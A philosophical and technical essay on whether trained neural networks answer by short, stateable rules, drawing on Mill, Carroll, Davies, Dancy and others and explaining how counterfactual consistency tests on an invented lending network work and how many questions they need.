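# Do neural networks infer by stateable generalisations, and can counterfactual consistency tests tell?

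## What it means for an inference to rest on a stateable generalisation

An artificial neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples and then gives answers about new cases. A stateable generalisation is a rule that covers many cases, is short enough to write down and use, and uses only terms a person understands. Since the 1980s, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disagreed about whether such a rule accounts for a trained network's answers, or whether the network gets from old cases to new ones in some way that no usable rule captures. The difference matters to anyone who wants to predict the network's next answer without running it, or to tell a customer why a lender turned her down.

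### How a network learns

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a network as layers of connected nodes, with a number, called a weight, on each connection. A node multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's answers and adjusts the weights to reduce it, over as many as billions of examples.

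A single node can illustrate this. Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a guarantor, a steady income and a past default. The node's weights for these features start at 1, 1 and −1 respectively, and it approves an applicant whenever the weights of the features they have add up to 1 or more. The training examples are old decisions by the lender's staff.

In the first example, staff approved an applicant with a guarantor, a past default and no steady income. The node's sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so it refuses. The training procedure corrects a wrong refusal by adding 1 to the weight of every feature the applicant has, so the weights become 2 for a guarantor, 1 for a steady income and 0 for a past default. The second applicant has a steady income, a past default and no guarantor, and staff refused. The node's sum is 1, so it approves, and the procedure subtracts 1 from the weights for income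 and default, leaving 2, 0 and −1. The third applicant has only a steady income. Staff approved, the node refuses, and the correction brings the weights to 2, 1 and −1. Real training takes much smaller steps and uses a graded measure of error, but it works on the same principle.

| Guarantor | Steady income | Past default | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 3 | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | approve |
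| yes | no | no | 2 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 1 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | no | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | −1 | refuse |

Nobody typed a rule into this network. Its answers nevertheless fit one: *approve if there is a guarantor, or if income is steady and there was no past default*. They fit it in all eight possible cases, although training used only three. (With the pass mark fixed at 1, any weights that fit those three cases happen to give the same answers in the other five. A table filled in from the same three cases would have five blank lines.)

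Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in the same general way, but their task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train them on trillions of words from websites, books and other sources, then on example conversations and people's rankings of their responses. The developers write the training procedure and choose the data, and the procedure produces the weights. A large model has billions of weights, many of which contribute to very different answers, so trying to read rules off them is about as hopeless as trying to write the rules in beforehand would have been.

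A user can also give a language model examples without training it. The user may put a dozen decided loan applications into the prompt, the text that the model continues, and add an undecided thirteenth. The weights do not change, so the twelve decisions influence the answer only as input.

### When the question is trivial and when it is not

If any description counts as a rule, every network has one. The table above describes the lender's network completely, and so does the list "2, 1, −1, pass mark 1". Elman and colleagues argued roughly this way in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996). They said that a network computes a function and functions are "nothing if not rules", so there is little sense in arguing over whether networks have rules. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, reply that by this standard the planets have the law of gravitation, and there is no longer any question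 of whether something has rules. A sufficiently rich language can state any regularity. If-then rules can also carry out any computation, so even a program that copies the lender's decision on the most similar past applicant can be rewritten as a set of them. Hahn and Chater conclude that a claim about rules must specify a level of description.

With three features, the triviality is easy to overlook because the table's eight lines are not much longer than the rule. With 30 features, there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible cases. The rule about guarantors, incomes and defaults, if it still holds, still fits in one sentence, but reading the table at one line a second would take 34 years.

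We also cannot assume that a short rule exists. There are 2 to the power 1,073,741,824 ways to mark 1,073,741,824 cases "approve" or "refuse", but fewer than 2 to the power 6,644 texts of up to a thousand characters using an alphabet of 100 characters. Nearly all possible patterns of answers therefore have no description that short. Hahn and Chater describe a continuum with x = 2y at one end and an infinite random look-up table at the other. The claim that a particular network is near the x = 2y end could easily have been false.

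Whether a rule is short enough to count as stateable depends partly on its vocabulary, meaning the features it may refer to. If the vocabulary includes "bankable", defined as "such that this network approves", every lending network obeys the rule "approve the bankable". The same network's rule may take pages to write using only the 30 recorded features. The choice of vocabulary also depends on the reader. Budding (2025) notes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that a structure inside a network might have no description in everyday concepts but a perfectly good one in a specialised scientific vocabulary.

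Adding exceptions can make a rule more accurate, but it also makes the rule longer. "Approve anyone with a guarantor, except these forty people" is accurate only because it copies forty lines of the table, and with enough exceptions the rule becomes the table itself. Whether a rule fits also depends on the range of cases it is supposed to cover. Budding recounts a finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues about an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly because every horse picture in its training set carried a watermark. Within that collection, "say *horse* if there is a horse" and "say *horse* if there is a watermark" fit equally well, but they give different answers for a picture of a horse without the watermark.

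The Court of Justice of the European Union had to settle part of this question in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and European data protection law entitled her to information about the logic involved. The court held that merely handing over an algorithm, even one that describes the process completely, is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

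### Four claims that often run together

Someone who says that a network "uses a rule" may mean any of the following:

1. The network's answers fit the rule.
2. The rule is short and a person can understand it.
3. Something inside the network corresponds to the rule and causes the answers.
4. The network can state the rule.

Fitting a rule is the easiest condition to meet. A system's implied rule is the rule its answers would commit it to if they came from a rule. The system may or may not represent this rule. Planets, for example, fit the laws of motion without representing them. Hahn and Chater give the example of a driver who knows nothing about traffic regulations and stops at a red light because the colour is pretty. Her behaviour fits "if the light is red, stop" as well as any other driver's does, but the rule doesn't explain why she stopped and would poorly predict what she does when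 she sees a red lamp in a shop window.

A rule can also affect what someone does even if they cannot state it. Noam Chomsky held that speakers build sentences by rules that most of them could not put into words. A system or its owner can also give an account that had nothing to do with the result. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information indicating that she had very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had classed her as not creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive the mathematical formula and a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the firm's account against other cases.

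### Tacit knowledge

The claim about inner causes is the hardest to make precise, because no sentence inside a network states the rule. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to make it precise in 1990, and Budding has applied his proposal to language models. Davies distinguished three ways a system can relate to a rule. It has explicit knowledge if it stores the rule and retrieves it, as an expert system consults its database. It merely conforms if its inputs and outputs match the rule, however it produces the outputs. It has tacit knowledge, which lies between these, if it stores no statement of the rule but the causes of its answers are grouped in the same way the rule groups the cases.

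This means that three conditions hold. First, the inputs and outputs must mean something, which Davies calls semantic description. Second, where several cases share a pattern, a single component inside the system must mediate all of them. Davies calls this causal systematicity, and the component a causal common factor. Third, the inputs that share the pattern must also share a property that activates the component. Davies calls this syntactic structure, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

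Two more networks for the invented lender illustrate the conditions. The first network has two inner units. One switches on when there is a guarantor, the other when income is steady and there was no past default, and the network approves if either is on. The second network has eight inner units, each of which switches on for exactly one combination of the three features and stores the answer for that combination. Both networks make the same decision about every possible applicant.

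Disabling the guarantor unit in the two-unit network makes it reject three of the four kinds of applicant who have a guarantor. It still approves the fourth kind, with a steady income and no past default, because they satisfy the other half of the rule. Disabling an "approve" unit in the eight-unit network changes the answer for only one combination. So the two-unit network has tacit knowledge of the lending rule, and the eight-unit network merely conforms to it. The single node with weights 2, 1 and −1 is harder to classify. Its guarantor weight acts in all four cases with a guarantor, but no separate part of it corresponds to "income is steady and there was no past default".

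This gives Davies an answer to an objection W. V. Quine had raised against Chomsky. Quine argued that many sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and asked what could make one of them the set that guides a speaker who can state none. Davies replies that these sets of rules predict different results when someone interferes with the mechanism.

Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. They represent an input as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with context, so "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" need not share an identical element that stands for coffee. Without a shared property, nothing engages a common factor. Budding relaxes this condition. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs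 down the same path, even where no element is identical.

Whether they do take the same path is an empirical question, and Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues. They corrupted a language model's inner activity until it could no longer complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the right answer back. Next they altered weights in the middle layers so that the model would answer "Rome". The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if the answers depended on a common factor rather than on separately memorised sentences. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits at the place the first step had identified. The "rule" is also only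 a single fact under many phrasings, which is much narrower than a lending policy.

A later and more damaging result comes from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), which describes models edited to give English as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Given the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models confidently continue with "English". They do so whether the edit and the test sentence are affirmative or negated. An edit that ties the name to the word "English" would pass every test with paraphrases, and it would be a common factor of a sort, but for the wrong pattern. The editing method may itself create this shortcut, so the result does not show that the unedited model lacked tacit knowledge of the fact. But success with paraphrases supports Budding's conclusion less than it seemed to.

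Hahn and Chater would ask for more than Davies does. For them, following a rule requires a representation of the regularity, in a format that deserves the name "rule", and they doubted that the weights of the networks of their day represented anything. They judged the claim that a system follows rules by what else it allows one to predict. For a classical rule-based system, one can predict that it can learn something new by being told it, and that the new knowledge will interact with what it already holds. A present-day language model that applies a lending policy pasted into its prompt does learn by being told, which the older networks did not. The Darrieux edits fail the second part of this test, because the inserted fact does not combine properly with the word "not".

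### Counterfactual consistency

Most people who want to know whether a network follows a rule can give it further cases, but cannot open it up and disable parts of it. A counterfactual variant is a case changed in chosen respects and given to the same system. Counterfactual consistency is agreement between the system's answers to such variants and what a rule, or a class of rules, requires. If the system used a rule to reach its original answer, changing a detail should change the answer exactly when the rule requires a different one.

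A lending network approves an applicant with a steady income, no past default and no guarantor. A tester then resubmits the application with one change, a past default. The lending rule now requires a refusal. If the network refuses, its two answers are consistent with the rule. If it approves again, they are not, however well its earlier answers matched the rule. Two approvals would still be consistent with the broader class of rules under which a past default never helps an applicant. For this pair, that class excludes only a refusal without the default and an approval with it.

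Linguists use the same method when they compare the probabilities a language model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Millière and Buckner explain that a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer "is". The Court of Justice of the European Union described a similar comparison when it suggested that a firm might tell a customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

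Passing such a test supports the claim that the answers fit the rule. It isn't direct evidence of what produces them inside the network, since the lender's two-unit and eight-unit networks get the same result on every such test. A network's size can add some evidence. Storing an answer for every combination of 30 features takes more than a billion entries, and Millière and Buckner report that language models can memorise only a bounded amount. If a network is too small to hold the table but still agrees with the rule on many well-chosen variants that it wasn't trained on, it is probably not just looking answers up. It may still be classifying each applicant by resemblance to past ones, which psychologists have long contrasted with using rules. Hahn and Chater point out that copying the most similar known case can work just as well as a rule, because similar cases tend to share the regularity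 that the rule states.

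## Philosophical arguments about inference from case to case

The idea of drawing inferences by copying the most similar known case is much older than neural networks. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that all inference goes from particular cases to particular cases, and that general rules are only records of such inferences. Philosophers have since argued over whether this kind of reasoning depends on a rule, and whether it could succeed if no rule existed. Most wrote about people, but several used neural networks as examples.

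### Mill on particular cases

Mill starts with a textbook syllogism, which concludes that the Duke of Wellington, who was still alive when the book came out, is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. Mill argues that no one could learn the conclusion this way, because we can't be sure that all men are mortal unless we are already sure that the duke is. He thinks our real reason for believing the duke will die is that John, Thomas and everyone else from earlier generations died. Whether or not those deaths are enough evidence, putting "all men are mortal" between them and the conclusion doesn't add any.

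Mill concludes that "all inference is from particulars to particulars". He holds that general propositions are records of inferences already made and short formulas for making more. Godden (2017), in *Mill on logic*, calls them "inferentially inert". On Mill's view, someone who consults a general proposition is reading his own notes, and the evidence is what he observed before he wrote them.

Mill gives many examples of inference from case to case. A child who has burnt his fingers avoids the candle without having thought "fire burns". A village matron advises a neighbour about a sick child by remembering what worked for her own Lucy. A Scottish manufacturer hired a dyer from England, famous for his fine colours, to teach the other workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful. The manufacturer wanted to convert the handfuls into weights so that others could use the method, but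 the dyer couldn't do it, and nobody else learned his skill. Lord Mansfield advised a new colonial governor, who had to act as a judge without legal training, to decide boldly because he would probably be right, and never to give reasons because they would almost certainly be wrong.

These examples show that people can reason well without being able to state a rule, but not that there was no rule to state. An assistant could have weighed each handful before it went into the vat, and after a few weeks he might have had a recipe.

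Godden also reports an objection to the word "all" in Mill's claim. Someone who reads in a statute that UK citizens over 18 can vote in parliamentary elections can work out that Jim can vote, without observing any particular voters. Mill says that applying a law is interpretation, not inference, but whatever we call it, the reader has learned something about Jim from a general statement. A language model that applies a lending policy from its prompt is doing something similar, so Mill's claim fits what a system learns from examples better than what it does with instructions.

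### Why one inference commits us to many

Mill thought general propositions were useful for checking inferences. He argued that if our evidence justifies a conclusion about one new case, it justifies the same conclusion about every case that resembles the old ones in the same respects, so an induction good enough to prove one fact "proves an indefinite multitude of facts". We can therefore always write down the general proposition we have committed ourselves to and look for known cases that contradict it.

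Mill's example is a Roman living under Marcus Aurelius, who admires the emperor and his predecessor and expects the next emperor, Commodus, to be just too. If the Roman considers only Commodus, nothing will correct him until Commodus takes power. If he asks what general proposition his evidence would have to support, he may come up with "all Roman emperors are just", and then he will remember Nero and Domitian. In effect, Mill holds that every inference from case to case has an implied rule, and that we can test the inference by testing the rule. A counterfactual consistency test applies this idea to a machine.

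But the Roman can choose a different rule. He might say he relied only on the proposition that emperors of the Antonine family are just, and neither Nero nor Domitian belonged to that family. Until he says which resemblance he relied on, no counterexample can refute him. A network also comes without a statement of the resemblances it relies on, so a tester has to find out what they are by changing the features of a case.

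Another complication is that we reach "Socrates is mortal" with more certainty by arguing directly from past deaths than by first inferring that all men are mortal, because Socrates is more likely to be mortal than all men are. Bertrand Russell made this point in a passage quoted in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices* (Thagard, 2009). Suppose a lender's records make it 99% likely that any given applicant with a guarantor will repay, and that one applicant's repayment doesn't affect another's. The lender is right to expect repayment from each of the next 100 such applicants, but the probability that all 100 repay is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. The evidence supports the conclusion about each applicant, while the general proposition about all of them is probably false. Mill's check still works if the proposition is "nearly all of them repay", but a single counterexample doesn't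 refute that proposition.

### Carroll's regress

Mill extended his argument to the axioms of geometry. When two lines are each equal to a third, he said, anyone can see that they are equal to each other without having heard the general truth that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Lewis Carroll used the same axiom for a puzzle in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two statements:

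- **A.** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise declines to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write this down as another statement, C, and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, so the Tortoise has him write that down as D, and then asks for E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached the thousand-and-first step.

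Lander University's *A Commentary on "Achilles and the Tortoise"* states the usual lesson of Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, that a rule of inference can't be one of the premises of an argument, because the argument would then need a further rule. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing a collection on Carroll's piece, report that no solution has won general acceptance in more than 120 years. Many scholars doubt that Carroll had a specific purpose in writing it.

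The dialogue does support the limited conclusion that any reasoner must at some point move from the statements it has to a new one without consulting another statement. If a user pastes a lending policy into a language model's prompt, something in the model has to get from the policy and the applicant's details to an answer. Adding "now apply the policy" only gives the model more text to process. In the terms Martin Davies used for tacit knowledge, a system's explicit knowledge can never fully explain its answers.

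Carroll's argument shows only that a network can't be reading all of its rules from a list. It gives us no reason to think that the network's answers lack a stateable rule, because a step that the reasoner doesn't state may still be easy for someone else to state. For example, a computer's processor jumps to a different instruction when a certain condition holds. The circuit that makes it do this isn't a line in any program, but an engineer can describe exactly what it does.

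### Transduction

The mathematician Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, gave the name "transduction" to a kind of prediction that departs further from rules. The usual method of learning from examples uses labelled examples to choose a rule, then applies that rule to new cases. A transductive method considers the labelled examples together with the new cases, and labels those cases without first fixing a rule for all possible ones. In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* (2009), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and his Princeton colleague Sanjeev Kulkarni stress that the method uses the fact that the new cases have come up, but not their correct labels.

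Suppose a lender has refused someone earning €1,000 a month and approved someone earning €2,000. It handles each day's new applicants together. It finds the undecided applicant whose income is closest to that of anyone already decided, copies that person's answer to the applicant, and repeats this until everyone has an answer. One of the new applicants earns €1,600.

| Applicants that day | How the answers spread | Answer at €1,600 |
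|---|---|---|
| €1,600 | €1,600 copies €2,000 | approve |
| €1,200, €1,400, €1,600 | €1,200 copies €1,000, €1,400 copies €1,200, €1,600 copies €1,400 | refuse |
| €1,600, €1,800 | €1,800 copies €2,000, €1,600 copies €1,800 | approve |

The same applicant with the same income gets a different answer depending on who else applied, even though the past decisions have not changed. No rule based only on the applicant's income can produce both answers.

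This would be an odd way for a bank to make decisions, but it makes sense for some other tasks. If the cases fall into two clumps with a gap between them, the unlabelled cases help to show where the gap is. A program that reads handwritten digits could learn something about how a writer forms sevens from a page of the writer's digits, even if nobody has labelled the sevens.

Harman used transduction to defend the view that someone can reasonably accept a particular moral judgement without first accepting an exceptionless general principle, even a tacit one that they couldn't put into words. Learning theory shows that direct inference to new cases can be more effective than going through a generalisation, and he saw no reason why moral cases should be different. He left open whether people reason this way, which he considered a difficult empirical question. In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*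 (2009), Harman and Kulkarni add that transduction might explain some experimental results that psychologists had taken as signs of inconsistency or irrationality. Someone whose answer about a case depends on which other cases accompany it will look inconsistent to an experimenter who assumes they apply a fixed rule to each case.

### Thagard's criticism and a test

Thagard separates two ideas in transduction. The first is that inference can go from old cases to new ones without a rule in between. He finds this idea in Mill and Russell, and in psychological work on analogy, on concepts stored as collections of examples, and on neural networks, whose weights are usually thought to hold statistical patterns rather than generalisations. The second is that the reasoner uses information about which new cases have come up. Thagard agrees that this is new, but he knew of no theory of concept learning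 that included it and no experiment showing that people can do it. Research on analogy came closest, because the purpose of an analogy affects which old cases people use.

He also argues that we want inference to give us explanations as well as correct answers. Someone who has seen many drunk people may correctly classify a staggering stranger as drunk. But to explain why the stranger is staggering, she needs the generalisation that heavy drinking impairs control of movement.

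Harman and Kulkarni reply that Thagard's examples may contain rules. Once training ends, a feed-forward network (one in which signals run only from input to output) defines a function from features to answers, and they count this function as a rule. The same goes for a system that copies the nearest stored example. This is right, but only in the broad sense of "rule" in which every network has one, and it doesn't show whether anyone could write the rule down and use it. The reply does establish a distinction between methods whose answer depends only on the case in hand and methods, such as the lender's, whose answer also depends on the other new cases.

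We can test for that difference by keeping the case and the labelled examples the same, changing the accompanying cases, and seeing whether the answer changes. A trained network that receives one application at a time will pass automatically because it has no access to the others, but a language model that receives ten applications in one prompt could fail. The tester first needs to know how often the model changes its answer when asked about the identical case again. She should also check the direction of any change. In the lender's example, extra applicants at €1,200 and €1,400 should push the answer towards refusal, while one at €1,800 should not. If any change to the batch produces random changes in the answer, the accompanying text is probably just interfering with the model's answer.

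A clear effect in the right direction would rule out any rule that mentions only features of the individual case, but it wouldn't rule out every stateable rule. The lender's whole procedure can be described in three sentences. "Approve the three highest earners each day" is even shorter, and it also makes each answer depend on the other applicants. If the answer doesn't change, a rule that mentions only the individual case is still possible, but so is copying from the nearest stored example.

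### Dancy's particularism

Moral particularists hold that good moral judgement doesn't depend on moral principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, sets out the view in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*. His main argument starts from what he calls the holism of reasons, the idea that a feature which counts in favour of something in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

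If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that swaps how red and blue look to you, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, not even as a weak reason that the drug outweighs. Reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against an intrusive law it may be a reason to do it. In *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Nate Jackson (2016) recounts another of Dancy's examples, in which having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if you discover that the lender stole it.

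Dancy also argues against more modest principles than "never break a promise". W. D. Ross had proposed that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it. Dancy asks whether this is true of a promise not to keep your next three promises. Defenders of principles can add conditions, such as that what you promised isn't immoral and that nobody forced you to promise it. Dancy replies that he sees no obvious point at which the list must end, and that the conditions play a different role from the promise itself. The fact that nobody forced you allows the promise to be a reason to do what you promised, but isn't itself a reason to do it.

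Changes of direction are compatible with a very short rule, however. "Believe what you see, unless you have taken the drug, in which case believe the opposite colour" fits Dancy's drug example perfectly. What the example does exclude is any rule that gives each feature a fixed weight, like the single-node lending network. Suppose a node answers "red" when its sum reaches a pass mark *t*, with weight *a* for "looks red" and weight *b* for "drug taken". It needs the following:

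- looks red, no drug, answer "red": *a* ≥ *t*
- looks blue, drug, answer "red": *b* ≥ *t*
- looks blue, no drug, answer "blue": 0 < *t*
- looks red, drug, answer "blue": *a* + *b* < *t*

The first two lines give *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t*. Because *t* is positive, *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works. A network with a layer of inner units can avoid the contradiction by using one unit for "looks red and no drug" and another for "looks blue and drug".

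If a tester assumes that a past default never helps an applicant and then finds a case where it does, Dancy's examples suggest looking for a third feature that reverses the effect before concluding that the network follows no rule. His distinction between reasons and the conditions that allow them to count is important for explaining a judgement, but not for predicting the next answer, because a predictive rule can include both kinds of feature.

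Dancy also disagrees with defenders of principles about what consistency requires. If a judge treats two similar cases differently, a defender of principles may ask for a principle that separates them. Dancy suggests that a particularist might ask only for a reason. Past cases show the particularist what might matter in a new case, but they don't establish that it does. A network that worked this way might reasonably give different answers to two variants of a case, even if nobody could say in advance which differences would matter.

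### Must a learnable concept have a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They describe someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides it was right. When she learns that more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. Her verdict reverses twice, but a short rule would fit all three judgements: do whatever leads to the fewest deaths, and keep your promises if no lives are at stake.

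*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, which concerns learning. We learn a word such as "right" from a limited number of examples, yet we can apply it to new cases. The best explanation, they say, is that the cases have something in common and we have picked up on it. What the cases have in common needn't be a single property. Suppose that the first and second of four games share one feature, the second and third share another, and the third and fourth share yet another. No feature is common to all four, but every game has at least one of the three. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this "one or another" property as a pattern, and they allow that a pattern may be enormously complex.

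Their second argument starts from the idea that words apply to things because of what the things are like. If right acts had nothing in common apart from being right, they say, it would be incredible that we apply the word so consistently. They point out that we ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and expect them to find a relevant difference between the two.

Tsu thinks that neither argument succeeds. He asks how people with limited minds could learn the pattern if it is very complex, and why nobody has written it down if it is simple. He then offers other explanations of how we use concepts. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people recognised robins as birds faster than they recognised penguins as birds, which suggests that we learn what typical members of a category are like. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that we learn generalisations with exceptions,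 so that we expect Tweety the bird to fly until we hear that Tweety is a penguin. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy likewise denies that learning from examples requires a kind of similarity that only a believer in principles can accept.

These explanations count against there being a property that every bird or every right act must have, but they count less against patterns in general. "Call it a bird if it is similar enough to a robin" is a rule once we say how to measure similarity, and "birds fly, except penguins, ostriches and so on" is a rule if the list of exceptions is short enough.

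Tsu's example of jade even seems to help his opponents. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, with different structures and chemical compositions, but we call both jade. Tsu says that "jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial a pattern for anyone to care about. But it is an excellent rule for predicting what a jeweller will call jade, and it is much shorter than a list of every piece of jade in the world. It would not be useful if it had two million alternatives instead of two.

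John McDowell's work gives Tsu a stronger reply. On this view, only people who share certain interests and ways of life may be able to see what unites the cases. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents, which Chinese people would recognise as an act of filial piety. A foreigner might notice everything that several such dances have in common, yet not know what makes them pious. So there may be a short rule in a vocabulary that includes "pious" and "disrespectful", but no usable rule in one of movements and costumes. Someone testing a network faces the same problem in deciding which features to include in her rules.

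### From a pattern to a rule someone can use

Paul Churchland describes an imaginary network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input units, 80 units in the middle and five at the top, one for each emotion, with 327,680 connections between the first two layers. Experience adjusts the connections until a happy face activates the right unit at the top, without anyone giving the network a definition of happiness. Churchland thinks that human moral skill works like this on a vastly larger scale, and that we should stop thinking of it in terms of rules. He adds that we can recognise an emotion in less than a few tenths of a second, and that the brain's cells are too slow to work through a long list of rules one after another in that time.

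The point about speed counts against a brain that reads out rules and applies them in sequence, but it doesn't show that no rule fits the brain's answers. Nobody wrote a rule into the single-node lending network, yet its answers fit one. Churchland's face network might likewise turn out to output "happy" whenever the corners of the mouth go up. To conclude that there is no stateable rule, he would need evidence that no short description fits, whether in terms of pixels, mouths or anything else. He illustrates how such a network could work, but doesn't offer one that anyone had tested on moral cases. Dancy also suggested that neural networks could support his view, but Guarini doubted this because of his experiments with networks trained on moral cases, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*.

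Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that anyone who can apply a concept to new cases has picked up on a pattern, it doesn't follow that the pattern can be stated as a rule. A trained network has a finite description, since we can print its weights. With a billion weights, four characters for each and 3,000 characters on a page, the printout takes about 1.3 million pages. This is far shorter than a table of answers to every possible text of a thousand characters, which would have 10 to the power 2,000 lines if the alphabet had 100 characters. So there is a pattern in the sense that the weights compress the table enormously. But nobody could use those pages to work out what the network will do next, or to explain a refusal to a customer. To conclude that there is a stateable rule, we need the further premise that the pattern is short in some vocabulary that people understand.

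Philosophers on both sides already accept a version of this point. Most agree that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), this seems to guarantee that some true generalisations connect moral facts to other facts, since one could list every possible situation in full detail and attach a verdict to each. But both sides generally refuse to call such a list a principle, because it is massively disjunctive, includes irrelevant details and explains nothing.

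Particularists need the opposite premise, that the exceptions to any moral rule keep coming until the rule is too long to use. Dancy's examples show that simple rules have exceptions, and he can fairly say that nobody has produced a complete list. That is some evidence for the premise, but people may, like Mill's dyer, be using a rule they can't state. One test is to take a large set of someone's judgements, or a network's answers, and look for the best rule with one condition, then two, then three, checking each rule on cases not used to choose it. If five conditions leave almost no errors, the pattern is stateable. If the errors disappear only when the rule has nearly as many conditions as there are cases, the rule is just a table of the cases.

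## How a counterfactual consistency test works and how many questions it needs

Anyone running a counterfactual consistency test has to decide which questions to ask and how many. For some purposes, 90 questions are enough even if the network could face a billion different cases, but no finite number is enough for others.

### The procedure on the loan example

The tester starts by fixing the vocabulary and the range of cases. For the invented lender, the vocabulary is three yes-or-no features (guarantor, steady income, past default) and the range is their eight combinations. Both choices limit what she can conclude. For example, if all her test applications carry the same postcode, she can't find out whether the network also reacts to postcodes.

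She then measures the noise floor, which is how often the network changes its answer when she asks about the same case twice. The lender's single node always gives the same answer to the same case, so its noise floor is zero. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may approve an application one time and refuse it the next. If 4% of repeated questions get a different answer, a 4% rate of change between two variants is not evidence that the altered detail mattered.

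Next she takes a rule and works out what it requires. Under the rule *approve if there is a guarantor, or if income is steady and there was no past default*, adding a default to an application with a steady income and no guarantor should lead to refusal, and then adding a guarantor should restore approval. She writes these requirements down before asking any questions, because it is easy to reinterpret a rule after seeing the answers.

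Agreement with the rule is stronger evidence that the network uses it if a rival account predicts different answers. The obvious rival is exemplar-based generalisation, in which the network copies the answer from the most similar known case. The lender's network learned from three past decisions, so we can work out what answers copying would produce. The last column below shows the answer from the past case that differs from the applicant on the fewest features.

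| Guarantor | Steady income | Past default | Rule | Nearest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | tie |
| yes | no | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| no | yes | no | approve | approve |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | approve |
| no | no | yes | refuse | tie |

Five of the eight questions can't separate the two accounts, but the one about an applicant with none of the three features can. Copying leads to approval, because staff approved the nearest past applicant, who had only a steady income. The rule requires a refusal, which is what the node gives. Weighting the features differently wouldn't make copying lead to a refusal, as long as a default has any weight. The only past applicant refused had a steady income and a default, and an applicant with none of the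 features is always closer to the one with a steady income alone.

With a commercial model, the tester seldom has the training cases, so she has to guess which ones the network might be copying. The reliability of her conclusion about the rival depends on that guess.

### Testing one stated rule

The tester can ask about every case when there are only eight, but 30 features give more than a billion cases, so she has to sample them. Suppose the network disagrees with the rule on a share ε of the cases. A case drawn at random shows no disagreement with probability 1 − ε, so *m* independent draws all show none with probability (1 − ε)^*m*.

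For ε = 0.05, this probability falls below 1% at *m* = 90. So if the network disagrees with the rule on at least 5% of cases, 90 random questions will reveal a disagreement at least 99% of the time. The number of possible cases doesn't appear in the formula, so 90 questions are enough whether there are a thousand cases or a billion.

A network can pass all 90 questions and still depart from the rule in a small share of cases. If it departs from the rule on 1% of cases, it has a 40% chance of passing, and the tester would need 459 questions to catch it with the same confidence. With 30 features, 1% is more than ten million different applicants. Passing also doesn't make the rule 99% likely to be right, since that depends on how plausible the rule was before the test as well.

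Noise can cause the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct rule. Suppose a language model follows the rule except for random slips on 2% of askings, which gives a noise floor of about 4%. Its chance of answering 90 questions without a slip is 0.98 to the power 90, or 16%, so a tester who rejects the rule at the first disagreement would usually be wrong. If she instead asks about each case five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a clean result rises to 99%, but the test takes 450 questions. This works only if the slips are independent. Repetition doesn't correct an error the model makes every time, such as misreading a particular phrase.

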